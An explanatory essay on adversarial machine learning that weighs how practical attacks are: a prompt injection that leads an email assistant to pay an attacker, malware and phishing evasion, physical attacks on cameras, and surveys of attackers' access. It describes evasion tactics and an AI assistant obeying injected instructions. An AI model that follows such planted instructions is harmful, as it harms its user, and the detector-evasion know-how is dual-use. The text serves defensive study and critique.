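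Their other two complaints mostly still apply. The attacker can still write anything and may not see what the assistant does between reading the email and contacting the bank, so strong attacks are hard to find. A realistic test needs a working imitation of an inbox and a bank, which takes a lot of work to build and extend.

But a clear goal also makes a better defence possible. Rando and colleagues see little hope of defences with a principled foundation. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that follow fixed rules. Suppose an ordinary program stands between the assistant and the bank and rejects every payment that is not on a list Ana has approved. If P(z) is the set of payments that go through when the assistant reads an email z, then

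P(z) ⊆ A for every possible email z.

This is a guarantee against all attacks. It holds even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads, as long as the program has no faults and the assistant cannot change the list. Researchers rarely manage to prove such a guarantee for a neural network.

The guarantee requires Ana to approve each payment in advance, and it covers only payments. The attacker could still make the assistant give her a false summary. No similar program can protect against jailbreaks in general, because nobody can list all harmful texts. The pessimism of Rando and colleagues is therefore justified for jailbreaks, but too broad for prompt injections that aim at a specific action.

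### Red teaming

*Red teaming* is an exercise in which people act as attackers to find weaknesses in a system, normally with its owner's permission. The term comes from military exercises. An attack is a method or a single use of it, while red teaming is an organised test that may use many attacks. For example, the company behind Ana's assistant is red teaming its own product if it asks its staff to send emails like the plumber's to a test account, but a stranger who sends the same emails to real customers is attacking them.

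The purpose also affects what counts as a good result. A criminal needs only one method that works and has no reason to record failures. A red team should report which attacks it tried, which failed and what it did not test. Respan, which has a commercial interest in the matter, recommends marking untested risks as untested instead of counting them as passed. It also says a system's "resistance rate" describes only one run, with a given scope and budget.

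In AI, "red teaming" often covers more than attacks. Respan describes a separate OWASP guide to red teaming that covers the model, how a company has built it into a product, the surrounding system and its behaviour in use. A red team may also ask a chatbot ordinary questions to see whether it gives dangerous advice to people who mean no harm. Such a failure may be serious, but it is not an attack in the sense used here, because nobody was trying to make the system fail.

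## What "theoretical", "practical" and "in the wild" mean

A researcher who calls an attack on a malware detector "practical" may mean only that the altered malware still runs, while a reader may think that criminals are using it. "Theoretical", "practical", "real-world" and "in the wild" have no agreed definitions in this field, and between them they cover at least six claims. For an attack that gets malware past a detector, these are:

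1. *Features*: Changing the numbers that describe the malware changes the detector's answer.
2. *Object*: Someone has made a real file with the required changes, and it still does its damage.
3. *System*: The file also gets past whatever surrounds the detector, such as other filters and human analysts.
4. *Product*: Researchers have fooled a product that customers use.
5. *Attempt*: Someone has tried the attack with malicious intent.
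6. *Harm*: An attempt succeeded and caused confirmed damage.

This order is a reading aid, not a standard, and attacks do not always follow it. The man who wore wigs to fool ID.me presumably never calculated any features, and researchers can fool one part of a product without getting past the rest. "Theoretical" usually means that only the claim about features holds, and "in the wild" should mean that someone has at least attempted the attack. "Practical" and "real-world" can mean anything from a working file to a confirmed loss.

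### Malware that still has to run

A detector usually converts a program z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z), before judging it. DREBIN, a research detector for Android apps, uses yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) examines the gap between feature space (these numbers) and problem space (the program itself).

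In feature space the attacker looks for a change δ such that the detector calls x + δ harmless. This is fairly easy because it only means changing numbers, as *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out. But a list of numbers can't be run, so the attacker also needs a program whose features are x + δ, and such a program may not exist or may not work. Images largely avoid this problem because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

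Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that an altered object must meet to be realistic. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. The object must still do what it did before, and must look genuine to a person inspecting it. It must also survive ordinary processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds and flags any program that scores above 0. A piece of malware scores +3, and the attacker finds a harmless-looking function call with a weight of −4. In feature space, he switches this feature on and the score falls to −1. In a real program, the call needs parameters and supporting code, which might add two more features with weights of +0.5 and +1. The score is then 3 − 4 + 1.5 = +0.5, and the detector still flags the program.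 Pierazzi and colleagues call such extra changes *side-effect features*, η, so the altered program z′ has

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

The attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, and it may help or hinder the attack. A successful feature-space attack is therefore necessary for a successful problem-space attack, but not sufficient.

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that meets their own conditions. They inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones so that it would never run, which left the malicious behaviour unchanged. They tested the attack on DREBIN and a hardened version of it, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Except where their software crashed, they were able to modify every malicious app that the detectors had caught so that it evaded detection, typically within minutes. They concluded that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat.

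The experiment is good evidence for the claim about objects but weaker evidence for the later claims. The attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector, which ran on the researchers' own computers. To check that the altered apps worked, Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started them on an emulated phone. They call this a smoke test because it could not explore everything an app does.

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, define a practical attack differently, as one that suits the application, preserves the file's function, runs automatically, and is adjustable enough to test a detector thoroughly. These are good requirements for a testing tool, but a criminal who has one working file does not need thorough coverage. By this definition, an attack can be practical even if it requires full access to the model. Some of their altered Windows malware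 also got past commercial products, which supports the claim that the method works against such products, but not that anyone has used it maliciously.

### Glasses, cars and security products

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames that made face recognition models fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. An attacker can print and wear the frames, so the attack can be carried out with a physical object. They also used smooth colour transitions to make the frames look like ordinary glasses. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, however, the attack assumed perfect knowledge of the model and was not robust to particular lighting or camera distances. The work therefore does not show that someone could use the glasses to get past a guarded entrance.

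The lane-marking demonstration went further because it used a car that was on sale. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed small stickers on a road and got a Tesla to steer towards the oncoming lane. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes another 2019 demonstration, in which projected images could make a vehicle stop or leave its lane. Researchers set up both demonstrations on a product, and neither is evidence that anyone has tried to cause a crash this way.

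Researchers at the security company Skylight studied Cylance's anti-virus software and found text that, when added to malicious files, made its learned detector accept them. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, since they did not have to rewrite the malware. Cylance issued a patch automatically in July 2019. Although the attack was very easy, Vassilev and colleagues count it among the demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. This is limited evidence of safety, because malware that evades a detector does not set off an alarm.

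In the Proofpoint case, researchers read information that the company's spam filter had added to emails and trained a copy of the filter on it. They then used the copy to get messages past the real filter. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, object that Proofpoint's other defences were not part of the test and still worked. The attack fooled a live product but did not show that a malicious email would get through the whole system.

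Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported two further attacks. One targeted a detector of traffic between malware and the people controlling it. The researchers removed details that such traffic does not usually need, and the detector labelled the result benign with more than 80% confidence, according to the case study on PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces MITRE ATLAS data. The other altered the web addresses that networks of hijacked computers generate. Vassilev and colleagues describe the targets only as detectors, not as products in use, so it is safer to rank both cases below the Cylance one.

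A claim about a complete system is often the hardest kind to check from outside. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users, concluded that the adversarial examples most studied in research were "not a significant concern for real-world deployments", and that cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the software and the models. In video, an altered object might fool a model in one frame but not the next. But the surrounding software also created weaknesses. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model would act on it. Testing a single model can therefore overstate the danger or miss it. These conclusions are based on one organisation's systems in 2020 and do not cover today's language-model assistants.

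### What the catalogues record

MITRE ATLAS labels its case studies as either exercises or incidents. An *exercise* is a demonstration by researchers or testers, and an *incident* involves a real attacker. PromptRiskDB shows the label "exercise" for the Cylance case and for the Palo Alto Networks attack on web addresses. The label doesn't show how far a demonstration got, so an attack on a widely sold product has the same label as one on a test model. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), ATLAS has added a filter for the maturity of techniques. A mature technique may still fail against a particular product.

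The dates can also be misleading. PromptRiskDB dates the Cylance case to 7 September 2019, more than six weeks after the patch began to reach customers.

Security bodies have recorded some of these weaknesses as they do ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC published a note on Cylance, and the Proofpoint weakness has a CVE identifier, a number in the main public list of software vulnerabilities. A flaw gets an identifier when someone reports it and a recognised body lists it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

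A record that mentions a patch also needs careful reading if the flaw is in a learned model. An engineer can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line of code, but a model that gives too much weight to one harmless-looking phrase may do the same with many others. CERT/CC was unsure whether Cylance's patch would stop similar easy methods, and recommended additional layers of protection.

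### How one document shifts between meanings

The NIST report shows how easily these claims are confused. In their introduction, Vassilev and colleagues write that well-known adversarial perturbations "have caused" autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and people wearing glasses to be misidentified "in high-security settings". A reader could easily conclude that there had been accidents on public roads and intruders in guarded buildings.

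They are more careful in their later section on evasion in the real world. There they say that many of the attacks were shown only in research settings, and they separate the malware demonstrations from attacks in the wild. They do not include the swerving cars or the glasses among the prominent real cases. Elsewhere, they say only that printed glasses frames can mislead face recognition systems, and do not mention a high-security setting.

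"Have caused" is literally true of the cars if a demonstration counts, but the sentence doesn't mention that researchers arranged the event. Anyone who quotes it alone will make a demonstration on a product look like evidence of harm. Even the later section puts fraud against ID.me and researchers' tests of malware detectors under the same "real world" heading. It is best to cite the individual case and say who carried it out.

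### Eight "real-world" cases reconsidered

Raff and colleagues use a stricter definition. For them, a real-world attack takes place outside academia, against an organisation that does not want it, and with malicious intent. They examined eight supposed examples, mostly from ATLAS, and looked for six limits on the risk:

- The attacker has an easier way to achieve the same goal.
- The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
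- Measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
- Researchers used selected data and did not consider a full system.
- Researchers tested a real or realistic system, but it is unclear who would want to attack it.
- Researchers disclosed a plausible attack to the victim, but nobody has confirmed malicious use.

| Case | Limits listed by Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Text that gets malware past Cylance | Disclosed by researchers |
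| Proofpoint's spam filter | Disclosed by researchers; attacker's goal not met |
| Leak of a face recognition service's data and code | Disclosed by researchers |
| Copying a machine-translation model | Selected data; no clear attacker; attacker's goal not met |
| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Selected data; attacker's goal not met; easier alternative |
| Sound that fools a voice-identity check | Selected data; attacker's goal not met; preventable by other means |
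| Fraud against a Chinese tax office's face check | Preventable by other means |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None |

The hat shows what Raff and colleagues mean by a goal that is not met. Its wearer wants to go unnoticed, but a strange printed sticker on his forehead may draw more attention to him. The translation attack copied translation for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues estimate that copying the whole service would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so a competitor might as well build its own translator.

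Only the tax office case clearly meets their definition. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the face check and obtained $77 million. The Bing case involved no machine learning attack, by their own account, and Microsoft denied copying results in the way Google described.

The tax fraud also shows that these limits do not all reduce the risk in the same way. An attack that fails to achieve its purpose is probably not worth defending against, but one that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented can still cost $77 million if nobody has introduced those measures. Raff and colleagues offer a good list of reasons to doubt claims that an attack is dangerous, but each reason has to be checked against the defences actually in place.

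They also sort attacks by type and by the attacker's knowledge. They call white-box attacks "impractical", because someone who can learn everything about a company's model probably has easier ways to harm the company. Yet their own table lists Cylance as white-box evasion, and they accept that a more robust model was one of the few good remedies there. Anyone could buy the software and study it at home. White-box attacks are therefore much more plausible when a company ships its model to customers than when it keeps the model on its own servers. (Their table also lists the hat under poisoning, although wearing it in front of a finished system is evasion.)

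To decide whether a robust model is worth having, Raff and colleagues compare the errors it would prevent with those it would add. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every attack fools the ordinary model, none gets special purchase on the robust one, and all errors cost the same, the two break even when

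z = A × p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, before counting the extra cost of training it. The result depends heavily on p, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating it by checking a random sample of predictions by hand. Their own values for different kinds of attack, such as "low" or "approximately zero", are judgments rather than measurements.

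### Why black-box does not mean practical

"Black-box" describes only what the attacker knows, so a black-box attack may still need more attempts than the system allows. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless call black-box attacks "the most practical".

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers have been counting these attempts badly. Suppose someone wants to post a forbidden image on a social network. If the network's filter accepts a trial upload, he can make another. If the filter flags it, he may lose his account. They therefore propose the cost

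Q<sub>total</sub> × c<sub>0</sub> + Q<sub>flagged</sub> × c<sub>flagged</sub>,

where Q<sub>total</sub> is the number of queries, Q<sub>flagged</sub> is the number that the filter flags, c<sub>0</sub> is the basic cost of any query and c<sub>flagged</sub> is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

One study ran existing decision-based attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. RayS, the attack that needed the fewest queries, used a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged. If a platform closed an account after ten flagged uploads, the attacker would need 25 accounts to disguise one image. The attacker might be able to buy that many, but the attack is harder to carry out than its query count suggests.

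These attacks get so many queries flagged because of how they search. Many look for the point between a forbidden image and an accepted one where the filter's output changes. With 1,000 possible points, repeatedly halving the range takes about ten queries, and roughly half of them are flagged because they fall on the forbidden side. An attacker who starts on the accepted side and moves one point at a time is flagged only once, but may need hundreds of queries to find the change.

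Debenedetti and colleagues used this trade-off to design stealthier attacks, which reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One of these attacks also evaded a commercial detector of indecent images, with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original RayS, so a black-box attack can work on a real product. Another reduced flagged queries by a factor of less than two but made at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. They think such attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

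*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that this work overlooked the cost of unflagged queries, since a stealthy attack may make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. The criticism is partly unfair, because the formula includes that cost and Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts. However, they often set c<sub>0</sub> to zero in their experiments, and a million uploads are not free. A network might also notice a million nearly identical pictures, even if its filter classifies each one as harmless.

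## What real attackers have been found to do

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far. There is much less evidence about people who attack learning systems for gain, and the main account is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Researchers usually calculate their attacks by following the gradient of the loss, but the paper argues that real attackers rely on simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against calculated attacks a low priority. The idea came out of a research seminar in July 2022, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

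### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They presumably meant adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because under the broad definition a fraudster's disguise that fools a face check also counts as one.

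They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to check whether a web page imitates the look of a known brand. Human experts review pages whose scores fall close to the boundary between "phishing" and "legitimate". The researchers examined such pages from July 2022.

Accounts of this study disagree about how many pages there were. The researchers' own slides give about 9,000 for the month, while Vassilev and colleagues give the 4,600 quoted earlier. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, also mention more than 9,000 but call them false negatives, meaning pages the detector missed rather than pages it was unsure about. Apruzzese worked on both studies, so 9,000 is the better-supported total, and 4,600 may cover only some of the pages.

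The discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because dividing the 100 "adversarial" pages by either total, to get 1% or 2%, does not give the share of uncertain pages that were adversarial. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data and set these aside. The 100 pages come from a small subset of the rest that they examined closely.

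Two researchers examined the 100 pages and tried to work out how each phisher had evaded the detector. In 25 cases the phisher had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 blurred the logo, and in 20 cropped something. Others had left out the name or the logo, stretched the logo, or put a pattern in the background. The counts for the eleven tactics add up to 147, which means many pages used more than one. Phishers have known these tactics for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

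The researchers inferred these tactics. As Yuan and colleagues point out, they would have to ask the phishers to be certain, and without access to the detector, nobody outside the company can check whether the blurred logo was what confused it. A logo may be blurry because the phisher had only a poor copy of it.

A phishing page also has to deceive a person, and Yuan and colleagues tested this on 470 people in the United States. Each participant knew that the study was about phishing and saw 15 screenshots, seven of them of legitimate pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, while the rest saw altered ones, some from the set of 100 and some the researchers had made to evade their own detector.

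People recognised the real evasive pages more often than the ordinary phishing pages, so the phishers' tricks seem to have lost them some victims. Three of the four laboratory alterations did not make pages easier to recognise. For example, adding a row of small pictures at the foot of a page fooled the detector, and when the page was so long that the pictures were out of sight, participants recognised it as phishing only 27% of the time. The fourth alteration, typing errors, did make pages easier to recognise. The comparison with the real pages is rough because they imitated only eight of the 15 brands in the study, but it suggests that phishers are not yet making the best evasive pages they could.

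### Facebook's spam filter and an evasion contest

Facebook's spam filter, the second of three industry case studies, has four layers. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, the first layers stop large-scale attacks. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

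The query-based attacks described earlier are poorly suited to use here, because the first layers exist partly to block floods of nearly identical submissions. These attacks also require seeing the model's answers, but Facebook's verdict depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which layer removed it or whether a learned model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" to its attackers. They report that attackers still get a small share of malicious activity through, with great effort.

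The third case study is a public contest from 2021. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the company supplied ten artificial phishing pages and seven detectors of increasing difficulty. Contestants had to rewrite each page's code so that a detector gave it less than a 10% probability of being phishing, without changing how the page looked in a browser. Each of the 70 pairs of page and detector was worth one point, and the number of queries decided ties.

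| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

A complete entry needed at least 70 queries, so 320 is remarkably low. CUJO AI's own testers had used about 5,000, even though they knew something about the detectors. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, encoded each page so that the detectors could not read its contents, and mixed in passages from the Bible to make the text look more natural. Spammers used innocent words in a similar way twenty years ago. The contestant in third place looked through popular websites until he found a homepage that all seven detectors accepted, and hid the phishing page inside its code. Both entries relied on knowledge of how web pages work instead of calculations about the model.

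Apruzzese and colleagues also found that, of the four teams with full marks, the winners submitted their solution last and the third-place contestant submitted first. A criminal who wanted to start a campaign quickly might have preferred the third-place method, which used 608 queries. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attacker's time.

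The contest is good evidence that expertise can be enough to beat a learned detector, but weaker evidence about what criminals do, because its tie-break rewarded teams for using few queries. When the Kaspersky team started, the leader already had full marks with 343 queries, and the team ruled out standard attack methods because they would have needed too many. An attacker with unlimited free queries would have had less reason to rule those methods out.

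### What researchers were studying meanwhile

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed every paper from 2019 to 2021 at the four leading computer security conferences. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three papers gave a cost in money, but these costs covered only expenses, and none measured the human effort involved. Papers on attacks typically counted queries instead, while papers on defences measured how much the defence reduced performance.

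The review supports the claim that researchers and companies were working on different problems, since systems like Facebook's combine several kinds of model with a good deal of ordinary software. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the findings of the individual papers still stand. They attribute part of the gap to the fact that companies rarely open their systems to researchers, and realistic imitations are difficult to build. The period they reviewed ended before most of today's language-model applications existed, so the proportions may be quite different now.

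### What access companies give to outsiders

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether an outsider could get the access that laboratory attacks require. They compared the answers with published surveys of six kinds of attack.

| Attack | What papers commonly assume | What practitioners reported |
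|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | Fewer than 11% take that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoor | The same, plus control of an input in use | 4.7% give outsiders access to both |
| White-box evasion | Access to the model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | 100–1,000 queries | 34.6% allow outsiders to submit inputs; 4.8% set a limit in this range |
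| Model stealing | 100–100,000 queries | 35.3% allow queries and show the output; about 12% set a limit in this range |
| Membership inference | Queries and visible outputs | 37.3% |

The sixth attack in their list, property inference, infers general facts about the training data from the model's parameters, which 4.8% of the practitioners made available to outsiders. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind all six attacks are met somewhere in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they usually do. The most common arrangements were to let outsiders submit inputs and see the results (33%) and to give them no access (25%).

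The figure for white-box evasion, 4.1% or about 11 people in the sample, is the most relevant here because an attacker who has the model can calculate its gradient directly. But it probably understates how many of these systems someone could attack with gradients, because an attacker can also calculate them on a substitute. Almost half of the practitioners (48%) had taken someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker may be able to download it and use it as the substitute.

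Existing research on query-based attacks applies to more systems than the 4.8% in the table suggests. About 36% of the practitioners allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 13% were in between, where most of the research is. But an attack that takes 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which by the survey's figures make up about 24% of the sample. Reducing the attack to fewer than 100 queries would be a useful gain, extending it to at most another 20%.

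Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are self-reported and cover only the routes into a system that practitioners know about. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and about a quarter of participants skipped at least one question on access. Perhaps most worryingly, practitioners who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access. Grosse and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported cases of both poisoning and evasion in practice. Real attackers therefore do use these kinds of attack, although nobody has found them using the mathematical methods.

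### Masks, deepfakes and wigs

Fraud attempts against the identity-checking service ID.me show how much the count of real attacks depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Fraudsters have tried to pass its face check with masks, wigs and deepfakes (artificial images or videos of a person). All three count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, but they do not fit the narrow one comfortably, and a deepfake may not even have an original.

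NIST's main text requires the input to stay similar to the original. A wig that leaves most of the face unchanged might meet that requirement, but a full mask would not. NIST's description therefore excludes some of the fraud that its report lists as real-world evasion.

It also matters which part of the system made the mistake. A face check usually compares a new picture with the photograph on an identity document, and may separately test whether a live person is in front of the camera. If a deepfake closely resembles the person on the document, the model that compares faces correctly reports a match, and the mistake is in the test for a live person. If the New Jersey man's false licences showed him in the same wig, the comparison was also correct, and the system's mistake was accepting a forged document. Forging a licence is ordinary fraud, and any attack on machine learning in such a case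 is incidental.

These cases are therefore evidence that criminals attack systems containing learned models. They provide little evidence about whether criminals exploit the way those models learn, and none that they use optimisation.

### Intrusion detectors and malware detectors

Studies of network intrusion detection have mostly agreed with Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems, Especially Dynamic Ones* (2023) states its conclusion in its title. A dynamic detector keeps learning after deployment, so it may change after an attacker has worked out how to evade it but before he tries. The paper criticizes earlier studies of practicality for ignoring this.

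*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives more general reasons. A real attacker cannot see the gradients of a detector a company has installed, and these detectors are not built to answer queries from outsiders. The features of network traffic also constrain each other, so changes calculated from gradients may describe traffic that cannot exist. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are "blind" changes, made without querying the model or knowing anything about it.

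Constrained features are the strongest of these obstacles, because they limit attackers however much they know. Lack of access is a weaker one, since an attacker could calculate the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. The paper's conclusion also favours its own proposal. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks are resource-intensive and achieve little in this field, which makes its less demanding alternative look better.

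*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used GCG, an iterative search method, to attack a malware detector. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to identify which positions in a file are worth changing and to what values, then tries a number of these changes and keeps the one that helps most. Trying more changes per step improved the attack, but with diminishing returns, because the gradient had already identified the important positions.

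The researchers then considered the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. They replied that an attacker could run much the same search without them, by choosing changes at random and keeping the best. Some simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a share q of the possible changes are good enough, the chance of finding at least one of them in k random tries is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

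When q is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300. The gradient reduces the number of tries needed, but an attacker with his own copy of the detector can make thousands with little effort and without anyone noticing. If good changes were much rarer, say one in a million, the gradient would matter much more.

The two sides disagree less about how attackers behave than about what this means for defenders. The malware researchers accept that attackers may not use gradients, but see gradients as only one way to find a weakness that exists anyway. This reasoning is persuasive when attackers can privately test files against the same detector or a close substitute, but much less so when the detector is inside someone else's network, where each failed attempt may raise an alarm. The reassuring conclusions about network traffic may therefore not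 hold for software that a company ships to customers.

### From "none observed" to "none occurring"

Newer work has not produced a confirmed case of criminals optimising an adversarial example. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still said that there was no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. But it cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this, as the 2023 paper on intrusion detection had done for a similar statement. These papers repeat one observation and do not add independent ones. (Attackers do plant prompt injections on web pages, but they can write those in ordinary language.)

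The original observation was also limited because an incident database contains only what someone has noticed and reported, and an evasion attack succeeds when the defender does not notice it. Companies could look for these attacks in their own logs, but the logs are usually private. Apruzzese and colleagues could study the phishing pages only because a company agreed to share them.

Those pages were also a selected group, because the experts were shown pages that the detector was uncertain about. This made the study more likely to find some kinds of optimised attack than others. An attack that maximises the loss pushes the model towards a confident wrong answer, and a page that the detector confidently labelled legitimate would not have been in the sample. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change would stop just past the decision boundary, where the detector is less certain,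 so the resulting page might have been included.

Even a perfect random sample of 100 pages could not establish that something never happens. Let p be the share of pages that phishers made with optimisation, and r the chance that a researcher recognises such a page. The chance of finding none among 100 is

(1 − rp)<sup>100</sup>.

If 3% of all pages were of this kind and researchers recognised every one they saw, they would still find none in a sample of 100 about one time in twenty. If they recognised only one in five, the same would be true of a share of 15%. Nobody knows r, the proportion of such pages that researchers recognise. Eight of the 100 pages had patterns in the background, and a person looking at a pattern may not be able to tell whether a phisher chose it by eye or an algorithm calculated it.

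Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their paper's title. Their poster describes the problem as a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is impossible to provide, and says, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" Taken literally, this means they can prove neither that attackers use gradients nor the title's claim that they don't.

A better reason to believe that attackers rarely use gradients is that they have had little need for them. If blurring a logo gets a phishing page past a commercial detector, the phisher has no reason to compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for threat models that include the attacker's costs. But computing gradients may not be the main expense. Their poster quotes an unnamed commentator who says the costly part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an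 obvious common mark. Once someone has built such a tool, other criminals could use it without understanding how it works.

The economic argument also holds only while simple tricks work. If blurred logos and cropped pages stopped fooling detectors, phishers would have a reason to try something more elaborate, and the first sign might be an unexplained rise in losses. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore support research on forensic methods for recognising adversarial examples after an attack. Without them, a company could have complete logs of an optimised attack and still mistake it for an odd-looking web page.

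## Attacks first thought impractical and what became of them

Attacks that look impractical can become usable when someone improves the method or the target gains new abilities, though nobody has caught criminals optimising adversarial examples. Critics objected that altered road signs, poisoned training data and instructions hidden in web pages would not matter outside the laboratory. By late 2026, the three attacks had reached quite different stages.

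### Altered objects and moving cameras

Early work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could give the model an image file directly. A robot or a car takes its own pictures, so an attacker controls only the objects in front of the camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether changes to an image would still fool a classifier after the image was printed and photographed. They altered images to fool a standard classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. Software then straightened each photograph, cut out the images and gave them to the classifier.

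After an attack that took a single gradient step and changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, the classifier correctly labelled 36% of the photographed images, compared with 80% for photographs of unaltered images. A finer attack, which took many small steps towards an unlikely label, worked much better on the original files, where it lowered accuracy to 1%. It worked much worse in photographs, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 71% for unaltered images, because printing and photographing had destroyed most of the subtle changes.

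Each of these figures comes from about a hundred images. The attacker knew the model completely, and the phone pointed almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. But Kurakin and colleagues had done nothing to make their images robust to being photographed, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The best-known doubt came a year later, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the attack fails because a moving car sees a sign from constantly changing distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. From 0.5 metres, a network called YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered by a many-step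 attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack made little difference. They wrote that adversarial examples might prove to be a curiosity "with little practical impact" unless someone could make a change that worked from most viewpoints.

The evidence did not fully support the paper's title. At 1.5 metres the network missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Some changes calculated against a different network worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5, probably because they were coarser. Lu and colleagues had also tested only attacks that were not designed to withstand movement.

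Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replied by including the movement in the calculation. Let x be the original object, x′ the altered one and k the wrong label that the attacker wants. Let v be a random way of viewing the object, drawn from a range V of distances, angles and lighting conditions. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise E<sub>v∼V</sub>[log p(k | v(x′))] subject to E<sub>v∼V</sub>[d(v(x′), v(x))] ≤ ε,

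where E is the average over views and d measures how different the two objects look from the same view. At each step, the algorithm draws some random views, calculates the gradient for each, and changes the object in the direction that helps most on average. For a solid object, x is the pattern of colours on its surface. Each pixel in a computer-generated view is a weighted sum of those colours plus a constant, so the algorithm can work back from the picture to the surface.

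"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (Athalye et al., 2018) describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. In 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball an espresso 59% of the time. It labelled the turtle correctly in only 2% of the photographs and the baseball in 10%. This refuted the general claim that a change of viewpoint defeats the attack, although the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. A wider range of viewpoints also required a larger change to the object.

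### From a classifier to a car

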